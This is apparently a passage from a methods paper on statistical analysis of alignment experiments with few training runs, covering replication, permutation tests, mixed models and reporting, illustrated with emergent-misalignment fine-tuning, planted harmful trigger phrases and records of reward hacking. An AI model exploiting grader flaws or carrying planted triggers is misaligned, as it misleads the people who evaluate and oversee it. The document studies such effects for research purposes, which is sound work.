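At 40 trials per person, within-person noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance of a person's average. For the fine-tuning recipe with a 20% misalignment rate and a five-point standard deviation between runs, noise from sampling outputs falls to the same share at about 250 outputs per run. Baker and colleagues therefore give good reason to draw a few hundred outputs from each run, but no reason to draw 10,000 from one run instead of training a second.

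In *Would you agree if N is three?*, Psarou, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2025) object to small samples in monkey research, another field that relies on them. If two of three animals show an effect, and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the 95% lower bound on the share of all animals with the effect is 9%. The bound is 18% for two out of two, and it takes five out of five to raise it above 50%. They recommend using either one animal, which is enough to reject the claim that no animal has the effect, or at least five.

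The advice to stop at one is less convincing for training runs than for animals. Psarou and colleagues want to spare animals, and a second and third animal add little to a statement about prevalence. A second training run harms nobody, and it gives a research group its first information about how much its runs differ. Psarou and colleagues' argument for using at least five animals applies equally well to runs.

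### Whole lakes without replicates

Ecologists often have only one lake to treat, because similar lakes are rare and an experiment can take years. Carpenter (1990), in *Large-Scale Perturbations*, agreed that experimenters should replicate whenever possible, but argued that they shouldn't avoid large systems just because replication is impossible. Two lakes per arm might even be worse than one if researchers forget that the test has little power and take a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. The money might be better spent studying mechanisms within a single treated lake.

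An untreated reference lake and records from both lakes before the treatment helped make up for the missing replicates in these experiments. *Randomized intervention analysis and the interpretation of whole-ecosystem experiments* (Carpenter, Frost and colleagues, 1989) used them in a simple test. The researcher takes the difference between the two lakes on each date, then compares the average difference before and after treatment. Randomly shuffling the dates many times shows how often a change that large would arise by chance.

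A test of this kind can show that a lake changed, but not why. Carpenter's example is ozone in Los Angeles, which fell sharply after a new freeway diverted traffic from the city and a new law changed the composition of petrol. Statisticians could establish that the fall was not random, but they needed other knowledge to attribute it to those events. Similarly, a fine-tuned model is affected by both its dataset and the randomness of its training run, and the test can't separate the two.

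Long records also let ecologists repeat a treatment on the same lake. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019), in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, describe 33 years of work on Peter Lake in Michigan, which received extra nutrients in nine of those years. They first checked that spring phosphorus levels were about the same whether or not the lake had been treated the year before, so each year could count as a fresh trial. Algae increased as expected in seven of the treated years. In the other two, the water was unusually dark and algae grew much less than the nutrients should have caused. An experiment run only in those two years would have given a misleading picture of how the lake responds.

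In an experiment on a single lake, the untreated years show how much the lake varies by itself. Fine-tuning runs can all start from an exact copy of the base model, but that copy can't show how much runs vary, because its weights never change. Measuring its misalignment rate a thousand times is like taking a thousand water samples from the lake on one afternoon. Control runs with different seeds serve the same purpose as the untreated years.

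Carpenter mentions a study that compared one treated lake with nine reference lakes in an ordinary t-test. An alignment group could do the same with one harmful run and nine control runs. If the standard deviation between runs is five points, the harmful run has to differ from the control average by about 12 points to be significant. With five runs in each arm, a difference of about seven points would be enough, so an even split is better if the group can pay for five harmful runs. The uneven design suits a group whose harmful run costs much more than a control run. It assumes that harmful runs vary no more than control runs, which is doubtful when the control rate is close to zero.

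A group could also imitate the repeated treatments on Peter Lake by switching one run between harmful and aligned data, as *An Emergent Mirage* did. Each cycle of misalignment and realignment is further evidence that the data change that model. But the model may not recover fully between treatments, and the cycles can't show how a run with another seed would respond.

Ecologists also used strong treatments. Carpenter, in *Replication and Treatment Strength in Whole-Lake Experiments*, considered changing the amount of predatory fish tenfold and sustaining the change for at least three to five years. Training on nothing but harmful examples is an equally drastic treatment. The ecologist David Schindler warned that it would be risky to predict the effects of slow, slight disturbances from such "sledgehammer blows" alone. A developer's dataset is more likely to contain a few bad examples than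 to consist entirely of them, and the effect of a few is much harder to distinguish from differences between runs.

Another approach is to compare several explanations instead of asking only whether anything changed. Carpenter compared seven models of how a pesticide moves through a pond, and data from one pond gave one of them a probability of 97%. Data from one fine-tuned model could likewise be detailed enough to choose between explanations of its behaviour. Choosing is still difficult when the explanations predict similar results for the one system studied. In *Evaluating Alternative Explanations in Ecosystem Experiments*, Kitchell, Cole and colleagues could not detect the effects of phosphorus, dissolved carbon or grazing on algae when they examined a single lake.

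### Many treatments inside one run

For some questions, one training run can contain many experimental units. Suppose a researcher invents 1,000 sentences and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. Privacy researchers call such planted text a canary. After training, someone who doesn't know the results guesses from the model's behaviour which sentences were in the training data. If the model retained nothing, about 500 guesses will be right, and the chance of 530 or more is only about 3%. The researcher can therefore test for memorisation without a second run.

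Each sentence receives its own randomly assigned treatment, so counting sentences as replicates is not pseudoreplication. As with a trigger in the prompts, the result applies only to the training run that was tested.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) extended the idea from many units per run to many experiments per run. They pretrained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and included ten experiments, which changed 1.8% of the training text. Five of the experiments repeated earlier work on memorisation, data poisoning and related subjects, and all five reproduced the main findings. The model answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated test questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for a similar model trained without the experiments.

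Sharing a run saves money, but it provides replicates only when an experiment has many separate units. Bordt and Pawelczyk also replaced 0.09% of the text with mathematics problems and found that the model reasoned better than one trained without them. That comparison has one run per arm, no matter how many test problems each model solves.

The design also requires that treating one unit doesn't affect another. König and colleagues write this condition as

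Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the treatment of unit i, for instance whether sentence i is in the training data, and Yᵢ is its outcome. The equation means that the outcome for one sentence depends only on its own treatment, not on which other sentences the model saw. This is hard to guarantee because every sentence changes the same weights. Adding canaries makes the estimate more precise, but it also moves the training data further from the recipe the researcher wanted to study.

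Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a way to check for this interference before a long run. They train a partly trained model a little further on text that includes a high proportion, about 1%, of data from one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment. They found no significant interference among their ten experiments, though the method doesn't suit one of them. When they applied the method to standard benchmarks, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours.

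Emergent misalignment is a form of interference, since training on one subject changes answers about others. Suppose researchers randomly pick half of 100 subjects and add bad advice about them to the training data. Misalignment rises from 1% to 30% on the chosen subjects and to 20% on the rest. Comparing the two halves within the run gives an effect of 10 points, but training raised misalignment on the chosen subjects by 29 points. If the misalignment had spread evenly, the comparison would have shown no effect.

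The design works better for narrow behaviours. A group could plant 40 trigger phrases in one model, pair a random half of them with harmful responses, and test whether those phrases set off harmful behaviour more often than the other half do. It would still have to check whether learning one trigger makes the model respond to the rest. To measure a general change in a model's character, researchers have to compare whole models, so each run provides only one unit of replication.

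### Ten conditions or ten seeds

The argument that repeated training runs take too much computing power is weak for small models. A fine-tuning run in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* took about 20 to 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, so ten runs would take between three and thirteen hours. The argument is more persuasive for large models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five training seeds per configuration for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one at 70 billion because of limited computing power.

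A group with a limited budget may also learn more from running ten different conditions once each than from running one condition with ten seeds. Carpenter argued similarly that repeating an ecosystem experiment in another region, with another team and perhaps other methods, broadens knowledge far more than replicating the original.

The earlier example supports this when the question is about an average across conditions. In that example, effects vary by eight points between datasets and runs vary by five. Splitting twenty runs across five datasets instead of one cut the standard error from 8.3 points to 4.2. Using ten datasets, with one harmful and one control run each, would cut it to 3.4. The group can then apply a t-test to the ten differences between harmful and control runs, because their spread reflects variation between runs as well as between datasets.

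In a design with few runs and many samples, conditions that test the same claim replicate one another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports the same pattern of misalignment before and after fine-tuning in all twelve combinations of three tasks and four models, each averaged over three seeds. If an effect were equally likely to go in either direction, twelve independent comparisons would all agree only once in 2,048 times. These twelve share tasks and base models, so the true odds are less extreme, but one unusual seed can't explain the agreement.

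The same design cannot show which condition has the larger effect, because the conditions also differ in their random seeds. Haseeb and Tahir's three models, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, had misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. All three also came to prefer misaligned answers more than their base model did. This agreement supports a general effect of bad advice. But the gap of nearly eight points between finance and medicine is only about one standard deviation of the difference between two runs, when each run's rate has a standard deviation of five points. A test on the 1,344 outputs per model would still give a p-value of about 0.00001.

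The problem gets worse when researchers single out the condition with the largest effect. In the example with ten datasets, the measured effects have a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and 44% of their variance comes from differences between runs. The largest of the ten will typically be about 16 points above the average. If the researchers repeated that condition with new seeds, the measured effect would fall by about seven points on average.

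Sharing one control run can also undo the benefit of testing many datasets. To save money, a group might compare ten harmful models with a single control model. If that control happened to be unusually well behaved, all ten datasets would look more harmful than they are. Sharing the control raises the standard error of the average effect from 3.4 points to 5.8, but a t-test on the ten differences misses most of the increase, because an error common to all ten doesn't add to their spread. When the datasets have no effect on average, the test gives a false positive about 28% of the time. Each harmful run needs its own control, or the analysis has to account for the shared one.

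*SimHack* (2026) describes two sets of records of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. One set covers 31 settings that differ in learning rate, order of problems and other choices, and can show whether hacking appears under many settings. The other has 20 runs, with ten seeds for each model, and can show how much the timing of hacking varies when only the seed changes. The two sets involve different flaws, so researchers can't simply use the spread between seeds in one to interpret the other.

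Estimating a large model's between-run variance from smaller models carries a similar risk. A group with five seeds at 20 billion parameters and one at 70 billion might assume that runs vary equally at both sizes. But Zhao and colleagues found that outcomes can abruptly split into two clusters once models pass a certain size. Near that size, five similar results from the smaller model would give false confidence in the single result from the larger one.

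## Designing and analysing a study with few runs

Suppose the group from the invented experiment repeats it with five runs per arm, using seeds 1 to 5 once in each arm, and draws 1,000 outputs from each run. The misalignment rates are:

| Arm | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9% | 12% | 18% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| Control | 7% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 10% | 8% |

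A test that treats the 5,000 outputs in each arm as independent gives the five-point difference a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵. Methods that account for which run each output came from give p-values from 0.001 to 0.06 on the same data. With so few runs, the p-value depends heavily on the method's assumptions, so the group should choose its method before it sees the results.

### One number per run

The simplest analysis reduces each run to its misalignment rate and applies a t-test to the ten rates. Krishnamachari calls this the safe default for a student project. The harmful rates have a sample variance of 12.5 and the control rates 2.5, so the standard error of the difference in means is √(12.5/5 + 2.5/5), or 1.73 points. The observed difference is 2.89 times that standard error.

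Student's t-test assumes that runs vary equally in both arms. It has 2R − 2 = 8 degrees of freedom and gives p = 0.020. Welch's t-test drops that assumption, which lowers the degrees of freedom to 5.5. It gives p = 0.03 and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 9.3 points.

Two recipes can differ greatly in how much their runs vary. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports test accuracies between 0.520 and 0.522 for three runs of one recipe, and between 0.665 and 0.699 for four runs of another. The standard deviations are about 0.001 and 0.016. Alignment experiments often show the same difference in variation, because a control rate near zero leaves little room to vary. If three control runs all score 0% and three harmful runs score 20%, 30% and 45%, Student's t-test gives p = 0.012 and Welch's t-test gives p = 0.049. Welch's is the better choice here, because the control runs contain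 no information about how much harmful runs vary.

Both versions assume that the runs are independent and their rates roughly normal. Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, note that the t-test tolerates fairly large departures from normality and keeps its error rate with as few as six clusters in total. When runs fall into two groups, the test mainly loses power. Suppose that, in both arms, 80% of runs have a rate of 5% and the rest have a rate of 45%. A Student's t-test with three runs per arm then gives a false positive only about 2% of the time, but it will also miss most real changes in the share of bad runs.

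Rates are safer than log odds when some runs have no misaligned outputs, because the log odds of a zero rate are undefined. Thompson and colleagues add half an event and half a non-event to every cluster to avoid this. With this correction, a run with no misaligned outputs has log odds of −7.6 if researchers sample 1,000 outputs and −9.9 if they sample 10,000, so the result depends on how many outputs they sample.

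With two runs per arm, the t-test is valid but nearly useless. Its 95% confidence interval is very wide with Student's version, and with Welch's it can extend as far as 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimated difference.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the datasets have the same effect, each run would have had the same rate under either label, and any five of the ten runs could equally well have been the harmful ones. There are 252 ways to choose five runs from ten. In the example, six of them give a difference of at least five points, three in each direction, so the two-sided p-value is 6/252, or 0.024.

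In a permutation test, the number of ways to assign the labels limits how small the p-value can be. With three runs per arm there are only 20 ways, so even if every harmful run scores above every control run, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

| Runs per arm | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest two-sided p | Smallest two-sided p with paired seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
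| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The last column is for a test that keeps runs with the same seed together and swaps labels only within each pair. This leaves 2^R arrangements, so the test needs six pairs to reach a p-value of 0.05 or below. In the example, all five differences are positive, but with five pairs the p-value can't go below 0.063. A design with one harmful run and several controls needs 19 controls to reach 0.05.

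The two kinds of test can give very different p-values. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each, and the worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one on all four measures. Welch's t-test gives p-values between 0.003 and 0.008, but a permutation test can't go below 0.10. The t-test's p-values are smaller because it uses the size of the gap relative to the spread and assumes a normal distribution. That assumption seems reasonable here. On the main accuracy measure, the original run in each arm was within 0.0015 of the average of the two later ones, while the arms differed by more than 0.04. A paper with results like these should report both p-values and the results of all six runs.

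### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model keeps every output and gives each source of variation its own term:

y = μ + βx + u + v + e

This extends the earlier single-arm model. The treatment effect is β, and x is 1 for outputs from the harmful arm and 0 for those from the control arm. The software estimates β and the variances of the run (u), prompt (v) and residual (e) terms. If every run answers the same prompts equally often, this model can reproduce the t-test on run rates, including p = 0.020 in the example. It is more useful when runs have different numbers of outputs or the treatment effect varies between prompts.

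Standard significance tests for these models assume many groups. In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016) simulated trials with three clusters per arm and no treatment effect. Uncorrected mixed models gave false positives in 8.4% to 8.6% of trials. The Satterthwaite correction to the degrees of freedom kept the rate below 5.2%. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends always considering such a correction. A simple option is to use 2R − 2 degrees of freedom, as in the t-test.

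Kahan and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of two blood transfusion policies, with 936 patients in six clusters. Every method gave an estimate of 0.7 fewer units per patient under the restrictive policy, but the p-values differed widely.

| Analysis | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated as independent | −1.1 to −0.4 | below 0.001 |
| Mixed model, uncorrected | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.01 |
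| Mixed model, corrected | −1.4 to 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Cluster-robust errors, uncorrected | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.01 |
| Cluster-robust errors, corrected | −1.8 to 0.4 | 0.15 |
| One average per cluster | −1.6 to 0.3 | 0.12 |

With few runs, the estimated variance between runs can also be zero. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* warns that with fewer than five groups, this can reduce the model to an ordinary regression, which treats all outputs as independent. In the earlier 20% example, with two runs per arm and 1,000 outputs from each run, the estimate is zero in about 6% of experiments, and the false-positive rate among those experiments is again 63%. If the standard deviation between runs is one percentage point instead of five, the estimate is zero in 46% of experiments, and the false-positive rate among them is about 12%.

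Some ecologists are less worried about small numbers of groups. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* (Gomes, 2022) found in simulations that having few groups did not strongly affect the estimates of the main effects or their uncertainty. *Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) recommends starting with a mixed model however few groups there are, and giving each group its own fixed effect if the estimated variance between groups collapses to zero. But that paper simulated plants along a temperature gradient on several mountains, so the treatment varied within every group, whereas a fine-tuning run has only one dataset. If each run gets its own fixed effect, those effects absorb the whole difference between the arms, and β can't be estimated.

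For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual way of fitting a logistic mixed model underestimates the variance between clusters when there are few of them. Thompson and colleagues simulated trials with 8 to 30 clusters and recommend either fitting the model by restricted pseudolikelihood, which reduces this bias, or using an unweighted t-test on cluster summaries. The t-test had more power when clusters were few and equal in size. Most fine-tuning studies draw the same number of outputs from every run, so there is little reason to use the more complicated pseudolikelihood model.

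### Cluster-robust errors

Cluster-robust standard errors, also called sandwich errors, don't require a model of how outputs within a run are related. The software adds up the residuals of each run's outputs, squares the total, and combines these squares across runs. When a run's outputs deviate in the same direction, their total is large, so the standard error reflects their correlation.

The uncorrected cluster-robust standard error works well with many runs but is too small with few, because each run pulls its arm's average towards itself and so appears too close to that average. When comparing two arms with R runs each, the estimated variance is too small by a factor of (R − 1)/R. In the five-run example, the standard error falls from 1.73 to 1.55 points, and software that then uses a normal distribution gives p = 0.001. If run rates are normally distributed, using this standard error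 with a normal distribution produces false positives 30% of the time with two runs per arm, 18.5% with three and 12% with five. Kahan and colleagues found the same 18.5% in simulations with three clusters per arm.

Didenko and colleagues cite advice from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller to use this method only with about 50 clusters or more. One correction kept the error rate below 5.2% in Kahan and colleagues' simulations, but corrected sandwich errors had the least power of the methods that Thompson and colleagues compared.

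### Resampling runs and prompts together

A t-test on run rates allows for variation between runs but takes the prompts as given. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, developed a method called the Multi-Bootstrap that covers both. It starts from a table of scores with one row per prompt and one column per run:

1. Draw R runs from each arm at random with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
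2. Draw the prompts with replacement in the same way, using the same draw for both arms.
3. Average the scores for the drawn runs and prompts, and take the difference between the arms.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The spread of the differences estimates the uncertainty.

If the arms share seeds, step 1 draws the same seeds for both.

Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 copies of BERT and tested whether swapping "he" and "she" in the training text reduces gender bias. They measured bias as the correlation between a system's gender leanings for 60 occupations and real employment statistics. The original copies scored from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the seed. Training each copy a little further on the swapped text lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). They then trained 25 new models on swapped text from the start, which lowered the average by another 0.064. For this further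 reduction, resampling only the seeds gave p = 0.005, resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053, and resampling both gave p = 0.132. Even 25 runs per arm can't support a general claim if there are few test items and the analysis resamples only the seeds.

The method's guarantee holds only for large numbers of both runs and test items. With few runs, it underestimates the variance by the same factor of (R − 1)/R, and its p-values are misleading. Sellam and colleagues define the p-value as the share of resampled differences with the wrong sign. If every harmful run scores above every control run on every resampled set of prompts, that share is zero. Two equivalent recipes will separate this way by chance, in the predicted direction, one time in six with two runs each and one time in twenty with three runs each. A group with few runs can still resample prompts, but should use a t-test for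 the runs.

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, estimate the sources of variation separately. For a benchmark in several languages, they write the variance of a score as

Var(score) = ν² + σ² + τ²

Here ν² is the variance between languages, σ² is the variance from the model's own randomness, and τ² is the variance from the choice of test items (elsewhere, τ² comes from runs). They estimate σ from repeated scores on the original test and τ by resampling its items. In a question-answering test of four models, average σ was 0.4 to 0.8 points and average τ was 0.6 to 1.2. The "seeds" in this test were five sampled answers per question from the same model, so σ does not measure variation from retraining. The same calculation works for training seeds if the group has enough runs.

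### Eleven models with two seeds each

Schreiber and Goldstein tested emergent misalignment with individual outputs as the units, but they published the gap for each seed, which is enough to repeat the test with training runs as the units. The p-values below are new calculations from those gaps. The first column of p-values uses only a model's own two gaps. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the gaps are 3.06 and 4.42, with a mean of 3.74 and a standard error of 0.68. The mean is 5.5 standard errors from zero, but p is still 0.11 because two gaps leave only one degree of freedom.

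| Model | Average gap | p from its own two gaps | p with pooled spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.74 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.82 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.53 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.12 | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
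| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.97 | 0.30 | 0.025 |

No model's two gaps are significant at the 5% level on their own. The order of the p-values is also nearly meaningless. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, with a gap of 0.27, has a lower p-value than DeepSeek-V3.1 because its two gaps are within 0.05 of each other. That agreement is luck, since the sampling noise in each gap is several times larger than 0.05.

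Pooling the variance across models gives a more stable estimate of the error. Each model's variance is estimated as half the squared difference between its two gaps. The average over 11 models is 0.28, which gives a standard deviation of 0.53. The average of two gaps then has a standard error of 0.375 with 11 degrees of freedom, so any average beyond 0.83 in either direction is significant. Four models show significantly more misalignment after insecure code, including two that Schreiber and Goldstein class as inconsistent. GPT-OSS-20B shows a significant effect in the opposite direction. After the correction for multiple tests that Schreiber and Goldstein used, the four results are still significant but the GPT-OSS-20B result is not.

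This calculation assumes that the gaps vary equally in every model, which is doubtful. Schreiber and Goldstein's output-level p-values imply that sampling alone produces standard errors from about 0.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to 1.1 for GPT-OSS-20B. The pooled standard error is therefore too small for some models and probably too large for others. For GPT-OSS-20B, sampling noise alone gives the average gap a standard error of about 0.74, so noise could produce the model's apparent improvement. The p-value for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is too small for the same reason.

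Pooling also assumes that each model's gaps vary independently of the other models' gaps. But the gap was on average 0.47 points larger with seed 200 than with seed 100 (paired t-test across the 11 models, p = 0.03). If a shared data order caused this, two new seeds could shift all the averages at once. DeepSeek-V3.1 would almost certainly stay above the threshold after such a shift, but Qwen3-235B, whose average is only 0.3 above it, might not.

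### A difference across fifteen runs

Pooling can also settle a comparison that no single pair of runs could. Seed noise undermined all but one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's accuracy comparisons. They trained some models only on examples with written reasoning, and put others through a second phase that added about 59,000 conversational examples without it. A single pair of runs differed by 6.3 points, which is within the seed noise. But over the whole project, the six models trained the first way averaged 73.6, and the nine trained the second way averaged 66.7.

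The reasoning-only model scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairings. Only about four of the 5,005 ways to choose six models from fifteen give a difference as large as the observed 6.9 points, so p = 0.0008. After Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed test questions that overlapped with the training data, the difference was 5.3 points (p = 0.016). They also found that models that went through the second phase failed to write the requested answer line 33% to 40% of the time, compared with 2% to 12% for the others, so part of the drop in accuracy is probably due to answer format.

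These were historical runs rather than a planned experiment, which weakens the evidence. The training data went through several versions during the project, and the versions were not balanced between the two groups. A permutation test that shuffles labels only among models with the same version has just 16 arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625. The observed result ranks second, which gives a p-value of 0.125. This neither confirms nor undermines the effect, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos say a balanced replication would settle the matter. All fifteen models also share one base model. With GPT-OSS-20B, the second phase was ahead by 5.6 points, but with only one run per condition.

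### Pilot runs and cheaper runs

Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise measuring seed noise before making any comparisons. A group can do this by retraining one arm several times, changing only the seed. These pilot runs also count towards the main experiment if the recipe doesn't change. The harmful arm is usually better for a pilot, because a control rate near zero may hide how much the harmful recipe varies.

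Before running a pilot, it's hard to guess whether results will vary more between training runs than between repeated samples from one model. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a mathematics test, while repeated sampling from one model varied by only about 0.006. But *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs, which is within the range of 0.2 to 0.8 points from resampling the answers of fixed models on one of its tests.

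A pilot of five runs gives a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, compared with 0.5 to 6.3 times for three runs. The true value is often higher than the estimate, so planning with the estimate is risky. After a five-run pilot, multiplying the estimate by about 1.6 gives a number at least as large as the true value 80% of the time.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) shows how a single seed can mislead when there is no pilot. With seed 42, the error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew to 2,600 examples, and one step of this improvement was statistically significant on the 1,000 test items. The team then retrained the model at all four dataset sizes with three new seeds. The average scores were between 0.0397 and 0.0407 at every size, and the best size varied by seed.

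Small adapters make extra runs cheaper. Smaller models do too, but using them requires assuming that effects and seed noise carry over to the large model. Repeating only the last stage of training also saves money, but every run then starts from the same chance result of the earlier stages. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, three runs of a final reinforcement-learning stage started from the same model, which was the most accurate of four made with the same recipe (0.699, compared with 0.665 to 0.670 for the others). The three final runs scored between 0.672 and 0.692, but they can't show how the whole procedure would perform from a more typical start.

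### Paired seeds

The benefit of using each seed once in both arms depends on how closely the two results are related. *FlowCred* (2026) gives the variance of the average difference over M shared seeds as

Var(difference) = (σₖ² + σⱼ² − 2σₖⱼ)/M

The first two terms are the variances of the two conditions, and σₖⱼ is the covariance between their results on the same seed. Pairing helps when the covariance is positive. In the five-run example, the two conditions' results have a correlation of 0.76. A t-test on the five differences has a standard error of 1.14 points instead of 1.73, and p falls to 0.012.

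*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends pairing. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that a paired design is equivalent to an independent one when the correlation is weak or absent. That is true of the variance, but with few runs pairing can still widen the confidence interval, because a paired t-test on R pairs has R − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 2R − 2 and therefore a larger multiplier. The correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 with three pairs, or 0.3 with five, before pairing narrows the interval on average.

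Sharing a seed may not make two fine-tuning runs on different data very similar. Nadaf trained three models on insecure code and three on educational code, using the same three seeds in both arms. An ordinary t-test on their final rates gave p = 0.04, while a permutation test gives 0.10. A paired t-test gives 0.14, because the seed with the highest rate in one arm had the lowest in the other. A group that chose its test after seeing the results could report whichever p-value suited it. Sharing seeds does no harm in itself, but the group should decide in advance whether to analyse the runs as pairs.

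### Borrowing variance from earlier studies

If the group can't do more runs, it can use an estimate of the between-run variance from earlier work on a similar recipe. In the original invented experiment, with one run per arm and rates of 12% and 8%, the four-point gap had a standard error of 1.34 points from sampling alone. With between-run variance added, the gap is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below 1.1 points. Published values range from about one to eight points, so the runs would have to be unusually stable.

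Using a value borrowed from another recipe assumes that it holds for the new one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge this about their own 7.7-point range, which they measured on one Qwen configuration and used to judge results from other models. It is therefore most useful to publish the threshold, here 1.1 points, so that readers can compare it with whatever estimate they trust.

### What a paper should report

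Krishnamachari's ten-item checklist includes defining the unit of analysis, running several independent seeds and reporting effect sizes with 95% intervals. Krishnamachari also suggests using at least ten seeds, but few alignment papers do. A paper with fewer seeds can still be informative if it gives the following details.

A paper should state the number of runs per arm next to each result, because it often differs between experiments in the same paper. This number should count complete training runs, and the paper should also mention any stage that several runs share.

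HALDETECT states that its new seeds changed the adapter's initial values, the data order, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and the state of the random-number generator, but not the training examples. Schreiber and Goldstein give only the seed numbers.

A table of the rate for each run takes little space and lets readers repeat the analysis under other assumptions. It also shows whether the runs form clusters.

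**The unit behind each interval.** *Projected Distillation* uses ± for variation between sampled outputs in some tables and between training runs in others, and explains which is which. The choice of unit can change a conclusion. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares several fine-tuned models by how closely their text matches a reference. On the main score, intervals based on test items separated one small model from the two others, but intervals based on seeds did not separate any of the models.

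**Discarded runs.** The Nepali paper reports that one of its runs diverged. Divergence may be part of what the recipe does, but it is easy to leave such runs out as technical failures. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had discarded seed 43, their estimated standard deviation would have been 0.14 points instead of 4.4. A group should set its rule for excluding runs before training, apply it to both arms, and report the results with and without the excluded runs.
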